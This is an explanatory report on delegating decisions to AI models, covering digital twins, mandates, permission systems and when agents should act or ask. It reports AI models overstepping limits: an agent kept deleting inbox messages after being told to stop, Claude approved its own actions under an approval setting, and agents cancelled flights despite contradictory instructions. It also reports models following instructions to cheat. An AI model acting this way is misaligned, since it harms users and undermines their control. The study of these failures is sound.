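Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, but their responses correlated better with people's own. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full record puts the two people in the right order. The correct order helps a researcher who wants to know which customers are keener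 on a product, but is less useful to a traveller, who needs the software to get her own answer right.

Peng and colleagues also describe five systematic distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins followed demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They leaned towards certain opinions, including greater acceptance of algorithms in hiring. They were also too rational and too well informed.

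Someone who wants a good decision more than a copy of her own mistakes might welcome the extra rationality. The slanted opinions are harder to justify. A manager who distrusts automated hiring could end up with a twin whose answers favor it, and she would find out only by testing it on that subject.

Park and colleagues got a more encouraging result on whether twins are too generic. Their best twins matched the real person on 73% of questions, compared with 64% for a model with no personal information, whereas Peng and colleagues found their twins closer to the generic model than to the person. Park and colleagues' newer model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues did no better overall with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A likelier reason is that Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes from other survey answers, while Peng and colleagues tested theirs on new subjects.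 The personal records probably contained little relevant to those subjects, since even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 people's answers to each new question made predictions that correlated with the actual answers at less than 0.29. A twin's good score on one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence that it will predict another kind well.

Later work on the same dataset shows that a good average can hide poor predictions of individuals. The original twins matched people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of what people achieved on their own retest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined how those twins behaved in 12 psychological experiments. In an experiment on framing, describing the same choice in different words shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among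 people who saw the same wording, the correlation between each person and their twin was 0.003, so shuffling the twins among the participants would have made practically no difference. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern with six other models. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and correlations across questions were medium to large. But correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins also lacked many human biases. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, the five models with reported rates refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

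Averages can also hide large errors for unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had them complete a personality questionnaire as each user. On openness to experience, GPT-4's scores were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample. But two small models were off by only 0.47 without seeing any posts. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will have a low average error despite large errors for people who aren't. The models are old, and newer ones may do better, but anyone who reports an average error should still report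 the errors for people at the extremes separately.

Few studies check twins against real choices with real consequences. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) distinguishes sounding like a person from deciding like one, and compares simulated customers with 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A twin that writes in someone's tone can easily seem more faithful than it is. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) reports that a simple rule based on an investor's recent activity remained a strong competitor to language models at predicting whether the investor would trade. Any personal twin should have to predict better than a rule that assumes the person will repeat their last choice.

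### A test with fifty decisions

A manager wants to know whether a twin could accept or refuse supplier renewals for her. She sets aside 50 past renewals that the twin has not seen, and it matches her decision on 44, or 88%. She also asks several colleagues to decide the same cases, and their majority answer matches hers on 42. A few weeks later she decides all 50 again without looking at her old answers, and matches herself on 46. The share of the available gap that the twin closes is:

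(44 − 42) ÷ (46 − 42) = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

That is less misleading than 88%, but it rests on very few decisions. Say she differs from her colleagues on eight renewals, and the twin gets five of those right. With 44 matches in total, it must also have got three renewals wrong where she and her colleagues agreed. So the twin differed from the typical colleague eight times and was right five times. A fair coin would do at least that well more than a third of the time. If the same proportions continued, she would need nearly 400 decisions before luck became an unlikely explanation.

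People's agreement with their own earlier answers on a retest is a useful reference point, but a twin's agreement with them can be higher. If a traveller chooses the refundable fare nine times out of ten, with no pattern to the exceptions, two of her own choices will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a twin that always picks the refundable fare will match her 90% of the time. Retest agreement can also be too high if she remembers her earlier answers, so it helps to leave a few weeks between the two rounds.

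She should also read the six mismatches. Some may be renewals she could have decided either way. But if the twin renewed a contract with a supplier she dropped for fraud, it has failed, however many of its other decisions matched hers.

### Trial runs

A trial run tests the assistant on live decisions. The assistant receives the real messages and data and records what it would do, without doing it. The person makes her own decision before she looks at the record, because seeing the assistant's choice first could influence hers. She then reviews the disagreements and marks the serious errors, using a definition she wrote before the trial.

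A test in which the assistant or twin makes no serious errors only puts an upper limit on its true rate of serious errors. If that rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 cases without a serious error rule out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. With 50 cases it is about 6%, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

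An assistant that makes 20 decisions a week takes 15 weeks to reach 300 cases. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, it would make about ten a year. That may be tolerable for restaurant bookings, but not for payments to new suppliers. Few people make enough decisions of one kind for a trial to show that serious errors are very rare, so they need another safeguard where even a 1% rate is too high.

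The requirement that cases be independent is also hard to meet. If the 300 cases are messages about only 60 trips, and an assistant that misunderstands a trip gets all its messages wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 60 and the upper limit closer to 5%. The person can add invented cases, such as a forged invoice, to test how the assistant handles rare situations. She should count those separately, because they can't be used to estimate how often such situations arise.

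A trial run also ends after the assistant's first action. For example, if its reply to a landlord is never sent, the landlord can't object, so nobody learns how the assistant would handle an objection.

### When a passed test expires

The test needs to be repeated when the model changes. Park and colleagues warn that their results come from a single model whose behaviour may change between versions, and some distortions differed when they compared it with the older GPT-4o. In Zhang and Ma's study, one version of DeepSeek reproduced 7 of 16 human biases and a later version reproduced 11. The manager can rerun her fifty renewals in minutes whenever the provider changes the model. But if she uses the mismatches to correct the twin, she needs new cases for the next test, because the twin will have been adjusted to fit the old ones.

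Changed circumstances are harder to notice, and telling the twin about them may not be enough. Zhang and Ma gave twins the date and news of events during the Covid-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the information, but their accuracy barely changed. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. A traveller whose employer has just halved the budget for trips should test the twin on decisions made since the cut.

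The person's preferences can also change. One way to check is for the person to decide some of the old cases again. If the manager once repeated 46 of her 50 decisions and now repeats only 38, her old decisions no longer reflect her preferences well. A twin that still matches 44 of them is following her earlier preferences.

### Whether a predicted choice is the person's own

Even if a twin passed every test, people could still disagree about whether its choice counts as the person's. Medical ethicists have argued about this for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but a 2006 review of 16 studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which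 would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of similar people. Critics objected that even a correct prediction of this kind ignores the patient's own values and reasons.

Brian Earp and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material specific to the patient, such as earlier treatment decisions. They argued that its predictions could be more accurate and would reflect the patient's own reasons more directly. In a reply published the same year, Nathaniel Sharadin denied that such a predictor was technically feasible or ethically desirable.

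The fidelity studies raise a problem for Earp and colleagues, because a model given personal data may not base its answer on them. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were closer to demographic stereotypes than to the people themselves. A medical twin like that would in effect be the older, statistical predictor, but would require collecting more personal data. The best prompted twins of Park and colleagues agreed with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, but only by 3.6 percentage points, and neither study involved treatment decisions by seriously ill patients.

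Better models could resolve that objection, but not the complaint that predicting a choice is different from making it. A stranger who correctly guesses that a traveller would take the seven o'clock flight, and buys it with her card, has still used her card without permission. An assistant she has told to book any flight under 200 euros does act with her authority, even if it picks one she would have passed over. A delegated decision is hers in this sense because she authorised it, and a good test result is a reason for her to do so.

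Defenders of the predictor can reply that an unconscious patient can't choose, so someone else must, and relying on a better estimate of her wishes shows her more respect. That seems right for the patient, but the argument is much weaker for a traveller who is in a meeting, since the software could ask her in an hour.

A person may also have no settled preference to predict. When participants in Park and colleagues' study retook the survey two weeks later, they changed about a fifth of their answers. Some of that is carelessness, but some people probably make up their minds only when asked. A manager who has never had to choose between keeping a loyal supplier and saving 10% may discover what she thinks by deciding. If a twin decides first, it supplies a preference she did not yet have. And if she has been trying to become less sentimental about old suppliers, a twin built from her past renewals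 will decide by values she no longer accepts.

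## Writing down what the assistant may do

An assistant's authority needs limits however well it does in testing, and these go into the mandate. A usable mandate covers the purpose of the delegation, the actions the assistant may take, how much it may spend and by when, what it may tell other people, what it must always refer to the user, when the permission ends, and how the user can withdraw it sooner.

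### A mandate for rebooking a flight

The traveller whose flight from Lisbon to Boston was cancelled could write hers like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | If an airline cancels one of my flights on this trip, get me to the same destination. |
| Permitted actions | Search for flights, accept a free rebooking or buy one replacement ticket. Give up the old booking only once the new one is confirmed. |
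| Time limit | The new flight must leave on the same calendar day as the old one, local time. |
| Spending limit | At most 150 euros extra for the whole trip, including baggage and seat fees. Count a refund only once the airline has confirmed it. |
| Disclosure | Airlines may have my name, passport details and card number. The person meeting me may have my new arrival time. Nobody may learn why I am travelling, and no seller may learn my spending limit. |
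| Always ask | Any overnight stay, any other destination airport, and anything this mandate does not mention. |
| Never | Say anything false to get a fare, a refund or a waiver. |
| Expiry | Midnight on the day I am due home. |
| Revocation | The "stop rebooking" button removes the assistant's access to my card and airline accounts at once. |

In the original example, her software bought a seat on a flight at seven the next morning for 140 euros extra. Under this mandate, it would have had to ask first, because although the price is fine, the flight leaves a day late and means another night in Lisbon.

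Much of the wording is meant to close loopholes. If the limit were 150 euros per booking, an assistant could spend 450 euros on a trip with three cancellations and still obey the rule. Without the sentence about refunds, the assistant would count a 500-euro ticket as 100 euros extra by subtracting a 400-euro refund that the airline may refuse.

The disclosure clause is probably the easiest to break by accident. An assistant that tells the colleague she will "miss the service" has revealed the funeral without using the word. Electric Elves, an early trial of office assistants, leaked private facts about its users. The clause can also cost her money, since an airline that waives fees for bereaved passengers won't know that she is one. Keeping the spending limit from sellers has a clearer benefit, because a seller who knows she will pay 150 euros has little reason to offer 90.

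Payment companies are now building systems that can check a mandate automatically. The furthest along in public is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. As Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports, Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in securely. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the mandate in two. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that one part sets conditions on what the software may buy and the other on how it may pay, including the amount, the card and the timing. A purchase made while the user is away goes through these steps:

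1. The shopping agent drafts the conditions. The user approves and signs them on a screen that must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
2. The agent finds an offer and signs that particular purchase with its own digital key.
3. The seller checks the purchase against the buying conditions, and the payment provider checks it against the payment conditions. Both must use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.
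4. Each returns a receipt. The agent may present further signed conditions only if it has received a rejection, which stops it from buying twice on one permission.

AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish, and it requires the agent to show each party only the conditions that party needs to check. The blogger ArthurChiao quotes instructions for an AP2 shopping agent that require it to leave the user's price guidance out of the mandate, because the merchant will see the mandate.

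A system like this can only check conditions written in a form it can read. A sample mandate in an earlier version of AP2's *A2A extension* specifies "cool red shoes in my size", a refund requirement and an expiry date. Code can check the date and the refund terms, but not whether the shoes are cool. In the travel mandate, price and departure date would work well as conditions, but an email that hints at a funeral would never reach the payment system.

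The traveller can't rely on any of this yet. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2 of the protocol as a pre-release. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that card payments do not routinely show what a consumer authorised an agent to do, and that the card-standards body EMVCo is still developing a way to include this information. Until that is ready, a separate card with a low limit is a crude substitute.

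### Rules, examples or a goal

The travel mandate consists mostly of explicit rules. The traveller could instead show the assistant ten of her past rebookings and tell it to continue in the same way, or give it a goal, such as getting her home soon and cheaply.

Rules are the easiest to predict and check, but they don't cover cases she didn't think of. Examples can convey preferences she would struggle to put into words, but ten rebookings may fit several patterns. If all ten were cheap flights on the same airline, the software might learn to favour the airline. A goal covers situations nobody foresaw, but it leaves the means open. Software that has to get her home cheaply might invent a medical emergency to get a cheaper seat, even though she never asked it to lie.

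People seem to use that openness. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave participants a chance to cheat. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting only sixes earned 60.

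The first experiment randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them, and differed in how they instructed it:

- With rules, they entered the number the program should report for each possible roll.
- With examples, they chose one of three sets of past reports to train it on. The reports were honest in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always six in the third.
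- With a goal, they set a seven-step dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. That fell to about 75% when they delegated using rules, 50% using examples and 15% using a goal. A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half of those who had the option delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

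Köbis and colleagues explain the fall by the moral cost of cheating. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the lying to the machine, whereas writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes them spell out the lie. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. If explicitness alone explained the fall, rules should have produced about as much honesty as reporting in person, and the researchers had not expected the drop to 75%. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

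The 15% figure also needs some caution. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. People who chose at random among the three sets of examples would have looked honest 33% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead, so the scoring can't explain the whole difference, but it may exaggerate it.

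The stakes were also tiny, since cheating on every roll earned only an extra 25 cents, paid from a research budget. A larger sum would be more tempting, but the lie would also be more serious and there might be a real risk of getting caught, so it's hard to say how the result would change. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a different game, about averting a shared loss.

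People seem less tempted to ask for cheating when they write a mandate in ordinary sentences than when they set a dial. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, close to the result for rules. They asked for no more of it from machines than from human agents, but the language models obeyed more often. Across the die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

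Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, the researchers' attempts to stop the cheating are useful for anyone writing a mandate. General reminders about fairness had little effect on most of the models in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. That is why the travel mandate includes a line about never saying anything false to get a fare.

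The three ways of instructing work well together. Rules can set the limits, a goal such as "arrive as early as possible" can guide the choice within them, and a few examples can show what she means by a reasonable connection.

### What makes the limits hold

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text given to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* argues that even well-behaved agents need tighter limits than human users because they are not fully predictable.

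Fixed code outside the model is the strongest way to enforce a limit. It checks each of the assistant's actions before they reach the tools that carry them out. If the limit is 150 euros extra, the code will always block a ticket that costs 151 euros extra, however persuasive the email that led the assistant to choose it. But the code can apply a rule correctly only if it has accurate information about what each action does. Yan built a system in which a language model labelled tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and code then applied the user's rules. In a simulation of "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have let through.

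Another model can check things that code can't, such as whether a message to the colleague gives away the funeral. But its verdict on the same message may change from day to day, and an attacker can write text designed to get past it. Users may not know that a model is making the decision. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved creating a draft itself instead of leaving the approval to the user, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

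The user can also decide each time. She has information that code and reviewing models lack, such as the funeral and how tired she is. But when prompts come too often, she tends to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Four of the five commercial agents relied on such prompts at least part of the time, and ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, with no way to approve any in advance. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for it, and it opened Gmail without asking.

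The traveller could sensibly have code check the price, departure date and expiry, have a second model check outgoing messages for any mention of the reason for her trip, and review only overnight stays herself.

Research prototypes do better on enforcement. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let permissions vary from user to user. They looked for little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and deterministic enforcement. They counted asking the user as deterministic enforcement. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 systems, but no system fully achieved all three. None had a mathematical proof that its enforcement code worked correctly.

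Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those only between sessions. That is a serious gap, because a person who can't correct a mandate has to get it right before she has seen the assistant work. Most of the commercial agents did better, but not reliably. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, a session that had permission to use a folder still had it whenever the user reopened that session. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could end the permission permanently only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date. Michael and Roesner's test is still worth copying. After revoking a permission, they asked the assistant to do what was now forbidden and checked whether it failed.

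### Standing rules in use

Users could write rules in advance instead of answering tiring prompts or relying on an opaque reviewing model. Yan tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages.

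One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Average result | Approving every action | Review by a model | Own standing rules |
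|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They received fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but the 13 seconds they saved could easily be due to chance. The assistant completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when people approved each one and 96.9% with model review, and Yan reports that completion was also high with standing rules. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

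The rules had little effect because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most overreach therefore led to a prompt, which participants usually approved. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

It's less clear why this group approved so much more. They were only asked about actions in categories they had set to "ask", so their "never" rules may have already removed the actions they disliked most. That can't be the full explanation, because even when the overreach blocked by rules is included in the total, 60% of overreach went through in this group, compared with 40% among people who had to review every action. They may have felt that writing rules had already made them safe, but the experiment can't show that.

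The measure is arguably too strict, because it counts actions that people knowingly approved as overreach. Someone who reads that the assistant wants to buy travel insurance for 12 dollars and says yes has authorised the purchase. Even among people who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which seems more like good service than a security failure. But some approvals did contradict what people had said they wanted. Participants using standing rules were asked 56 times to approve an overreach action that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

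The decisions in the study also had no real consequences, and Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, the standing-rules group still differed reliably from the group that approved every action, but not from the model-review group.

The categories were very broad, which may explain some of the reluctance to commit to "allow" or "never". "Spending money" covers both an airport ride the user requested and a lounge pass she didn't, so neither answer fits. But broad categories are not the only reason. All the private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they couldn't have known this in advance.

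A numerical spending limit would have helped. With a rule such as "at most 150 euros extra", the assistant could handle most rebookings without asking, whereas "ask before spending" requires it to ask every time. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, for example allowing messages to one particular colleague while still asking about new recipients. This seems worth trying because people would not have to foresee every case on the first day, but the experiment did not test it.

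### When the provider profits from the choice

An assistant can make mistakes or be manipulated by someone else, and the company that provides it may also have interests of its own. Suppose two flights to Boston meet every condition in the traveller's mandate. One costs 60 euros extra. The other costs 140 euros extra and earns the provider a commission of 15 euros. An assistant that picks the more expensive flight costs her 80 euros more without breaking any of her rules.

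Current permission systems offer little help with this. Michael and Roesner found that all but one of the 21 systems rely on the agent and provider being honest. The exception, GAAP, aims to keep private data from the provider, which would not stop a slanted choice of flight. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, but it checks only whether a purchase meets the user's conditions, and both flights meet them.

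The mandate can close part of the gap by including a rule for choosing among permitted options. The traveller could add: "Buy the cheapest flight that meets these limits, and keep a list of the others with their prices." She could then check the choice herself or with an independent fare search. This works for price, but much less well for a hotel, where the provider can always say that the more expensive one was quieter.

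Disclosing commissions helps a person less when she delegates a decision than when she gets advice. She can take a commission into account before acting on a recommendation, but if the assistant makes the booking, she learns about the commission only after the purchase, if she reads the receipt. She can't tell from a general notice that the provider "may earn commission" whether money influenced this booking. To judge that, she would need to know how much the provider earned and what it would have earned from the alternatives. Disclosure is probably most useful to people choosing an assistant and to reviewers who can compare many bookings.

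A duty of loyalty would go further by requiring the provider to put the user's interests first when they conflict with its own. It would rule out choosing the 140-euro flight for the commission, even if the provider had disclosed that commission, and it would cover choices the mandate never anticipated. A breach would be hard to prove, because one expensive flight can have many innocent explanations and users are poor at noticing this kind of loss, as Anthropic found in its test market. A consistent preference for flights that pay commission would show up over thousands of bookings, but only if someone outside the company could see the records.

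Such a duty would have to cover the goals a provider sets as well as its explicit instructions. A company can tell its software to maximise revenue per booking without telling it to steer customers, much as the participants with the dial never told the program to lie. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms that were set to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate, which created artificial price surges.

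## Deciding when the assistant acts and when it asks

A mandate lets the assistant make many decisions alone that it could get wrong. If the assistant asks about all of them, it saves its user little work, but if it never asks, it will make mistakes that a single question would have prevented.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999) worked out a rule for this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, partly to combine the approaches Maes and Shneiderman had debated two years earlier. His program LookOut read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in the appointment. LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This typically gives two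 probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

LookOut was unsure whether the user wanted help at all. A traveller with a cancelled flight almost certainly does, and the doubt is about whether the assistant has picked the right replacement. The same reasoning then needs slightly different terms:

- *p* is the probability that the assistant's choice is right.
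- *q* is the probability that the traveller's choice would be right if the assistant asked her.
- *b* is the benefit of a right booking, compared with doing nothing.
- *c* is the cost of a wrong booking, on the same basis.
- *k* is the cost of asking, including the interruption and the delay.

On average, acting is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, asking is worth *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* − *k*, and doing nothing is worth zero. The assistant should act when acting is worth the most.

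Suppose a right rebooking is worth 40 euros to the traveller, a wrong one costs her 200, and being asked costs her 5. If she would choose correctly 98% of the time, asking is worth 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 200 − 5 = 30.2 euros, which is better than doing nothing. If the assistant would choose correctly with probability *p*, acting without asking is worth 40*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 240*p* − 200 euros. Acting is therefore better than asking only if *p* is above about 96%.

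The comparison between acting and asking simplifies to:

*p* > *q* − *k* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The assistant can act alone even if it is somewhat less accurate than the traveller. How much less accurate it can be depends on how much trouble a question causes, compared with how much worse a wrong booking is than a right one.

| Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Value of asking | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
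| 200 euros | 5 euros | 30.2 euros | 96% |
| 20 euros | 5 euros | 33.8 euros | 90% |
| 20 euros | 15 euros | 23.8 euros | 73% |

The last row might describe a cheap, refundable ticket and a traveller who is giving a talk. Horvitz made the same point about LookOut, noting that a needless interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and a failure to help does more harm when she is in a hurry.

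Few people could say whether a wrong flight would cost them 200 euros or 400, but the difference hardly matters here, because doubling the cost only raises the threshold from 96% to 97%. The estimates matter more when little is at stake, as the last two rows of the table show. Horvitz also let users set LookOut's two thresholds directly if they didn't want to put values on outcomes.

Sometimes a fourth option is better than all three. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that is unsure about a flight could put a free hold on the seat and then ask, which makes both a delay and a mistake cheaper. (It still needs a plan for what to do if she doesn't answer.)

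The rule depends only on how well the decision turns out. If the assistant were right 99% of the time and the traveller 98%, it would never ask her, even about things she wants to decide for herself. The assistant therefore has to check the "always ask" part of the mandate first, and should apply the rule only to decisions that part doesn't cover.

### How far to trust the assistant's confidence

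A threshold of 96% is useful only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 96% of the choices it rates at 96% are right. Current models are often far from this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each solution and estimated the probability that it worked. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%. The predicted and true rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper also cites Barkan and colleagues, who found overconfidence in every model they tested in 2025.

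A consistent overestimate is fairly easy to correct. A provider can look up how often the model's past estimates of 90% came true and use that figure instead. When Kaddour and colleagues made this kind of correction for GPT-5.2 Codex, its average calibration error almost disappeared.

Poor ranking is a harder problem. Given one solution that worked and one that failed, GPT-5.2 Codex gave the working one a higher estimate 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, where guessing would score 50%. A corrected estimate from such a model would be close to 35% for nearly every task, so the rule would give nearly the same answer every time. Rebooking a flight is easier than these tasks, and the sample was small, so an ordinary assistant may do better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence, but concluded that agents' confidence scores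 are useful for ranking cases, though not as probabilities until someone recalibrates them.

Training can help a model estimate whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state, at each step, the probability that it would eventually complete the task. The reward for an estimate *s* was 1 − (*s* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70.

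In simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the trained model mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, an ability an assistant would need to notice that a booking is going wrong. The model was far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

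Providers could also use signals from inside the model to predict whether it will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), such signals predicted success better than the model's output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task environment. Ordinary users of commercial products cannot access these signals.

For now, trial results are probably a better guide than the assistant's reports about itself. If it chose an acceptable flight in 285 of 300 trial cases, its success rate is 95%. That is slightly too low for it to act alone when an error costs 200 euros, but easily high enough when an error costs 20. The rate is an average, so she can't tell from it when a trip is unusual. Fixed code can flag some problems, for example by making the assistant ask when a fare is far outside her usual range or two sources give different departure times.

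### Noticing that there is something to ask

An assistant also has to recognise when a case is unfamiliar or an instruction is incomplete. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task the agent should do and a version with one detail changed, for example by removing a value or making two records contradict each other, so that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing scores at most 25%.

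The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at noticing conflicting evidence. They were no more careful when the task was to change something than when it was only to write a report, which is worrying for delegation.

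In one test, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. The travel mandate requires the assistant to keep the old booking until the airline has confirmed the new one. This order protects the traveller even if the assistant misses such a contradiction.

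Software generated the tasks, but three reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. The most recent models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models may do better, but that isn't guaranteed. Newer Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while the GPT-5 series became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the questions agents ask. They withheld three to five necessary facts from each of 300 database and programming tasks and let the agents ask for them. A language model played the human and answered only questions about the missing facts.

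| Model | Missing facts it asked about: database / programming | Questions that were relevant: database / programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

With three attempts at each database task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% when it had all the facts and 39% when it had to ask for them. That drop is partly due to the test's design, since missing a single fact was enough to fail a task. The table, which is a fairer measure, shows that agents ask too few questions and waste many of them.

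Most of the gaps appeared only during the work, so the assistant could not ask about everything at the start. Claude asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, and 11% when it saw only the task description. So a traveller who answers a few questions before boarding may still face a new one during the flight. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task, so this weakness may not last.

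### When a prompt does more harm than good

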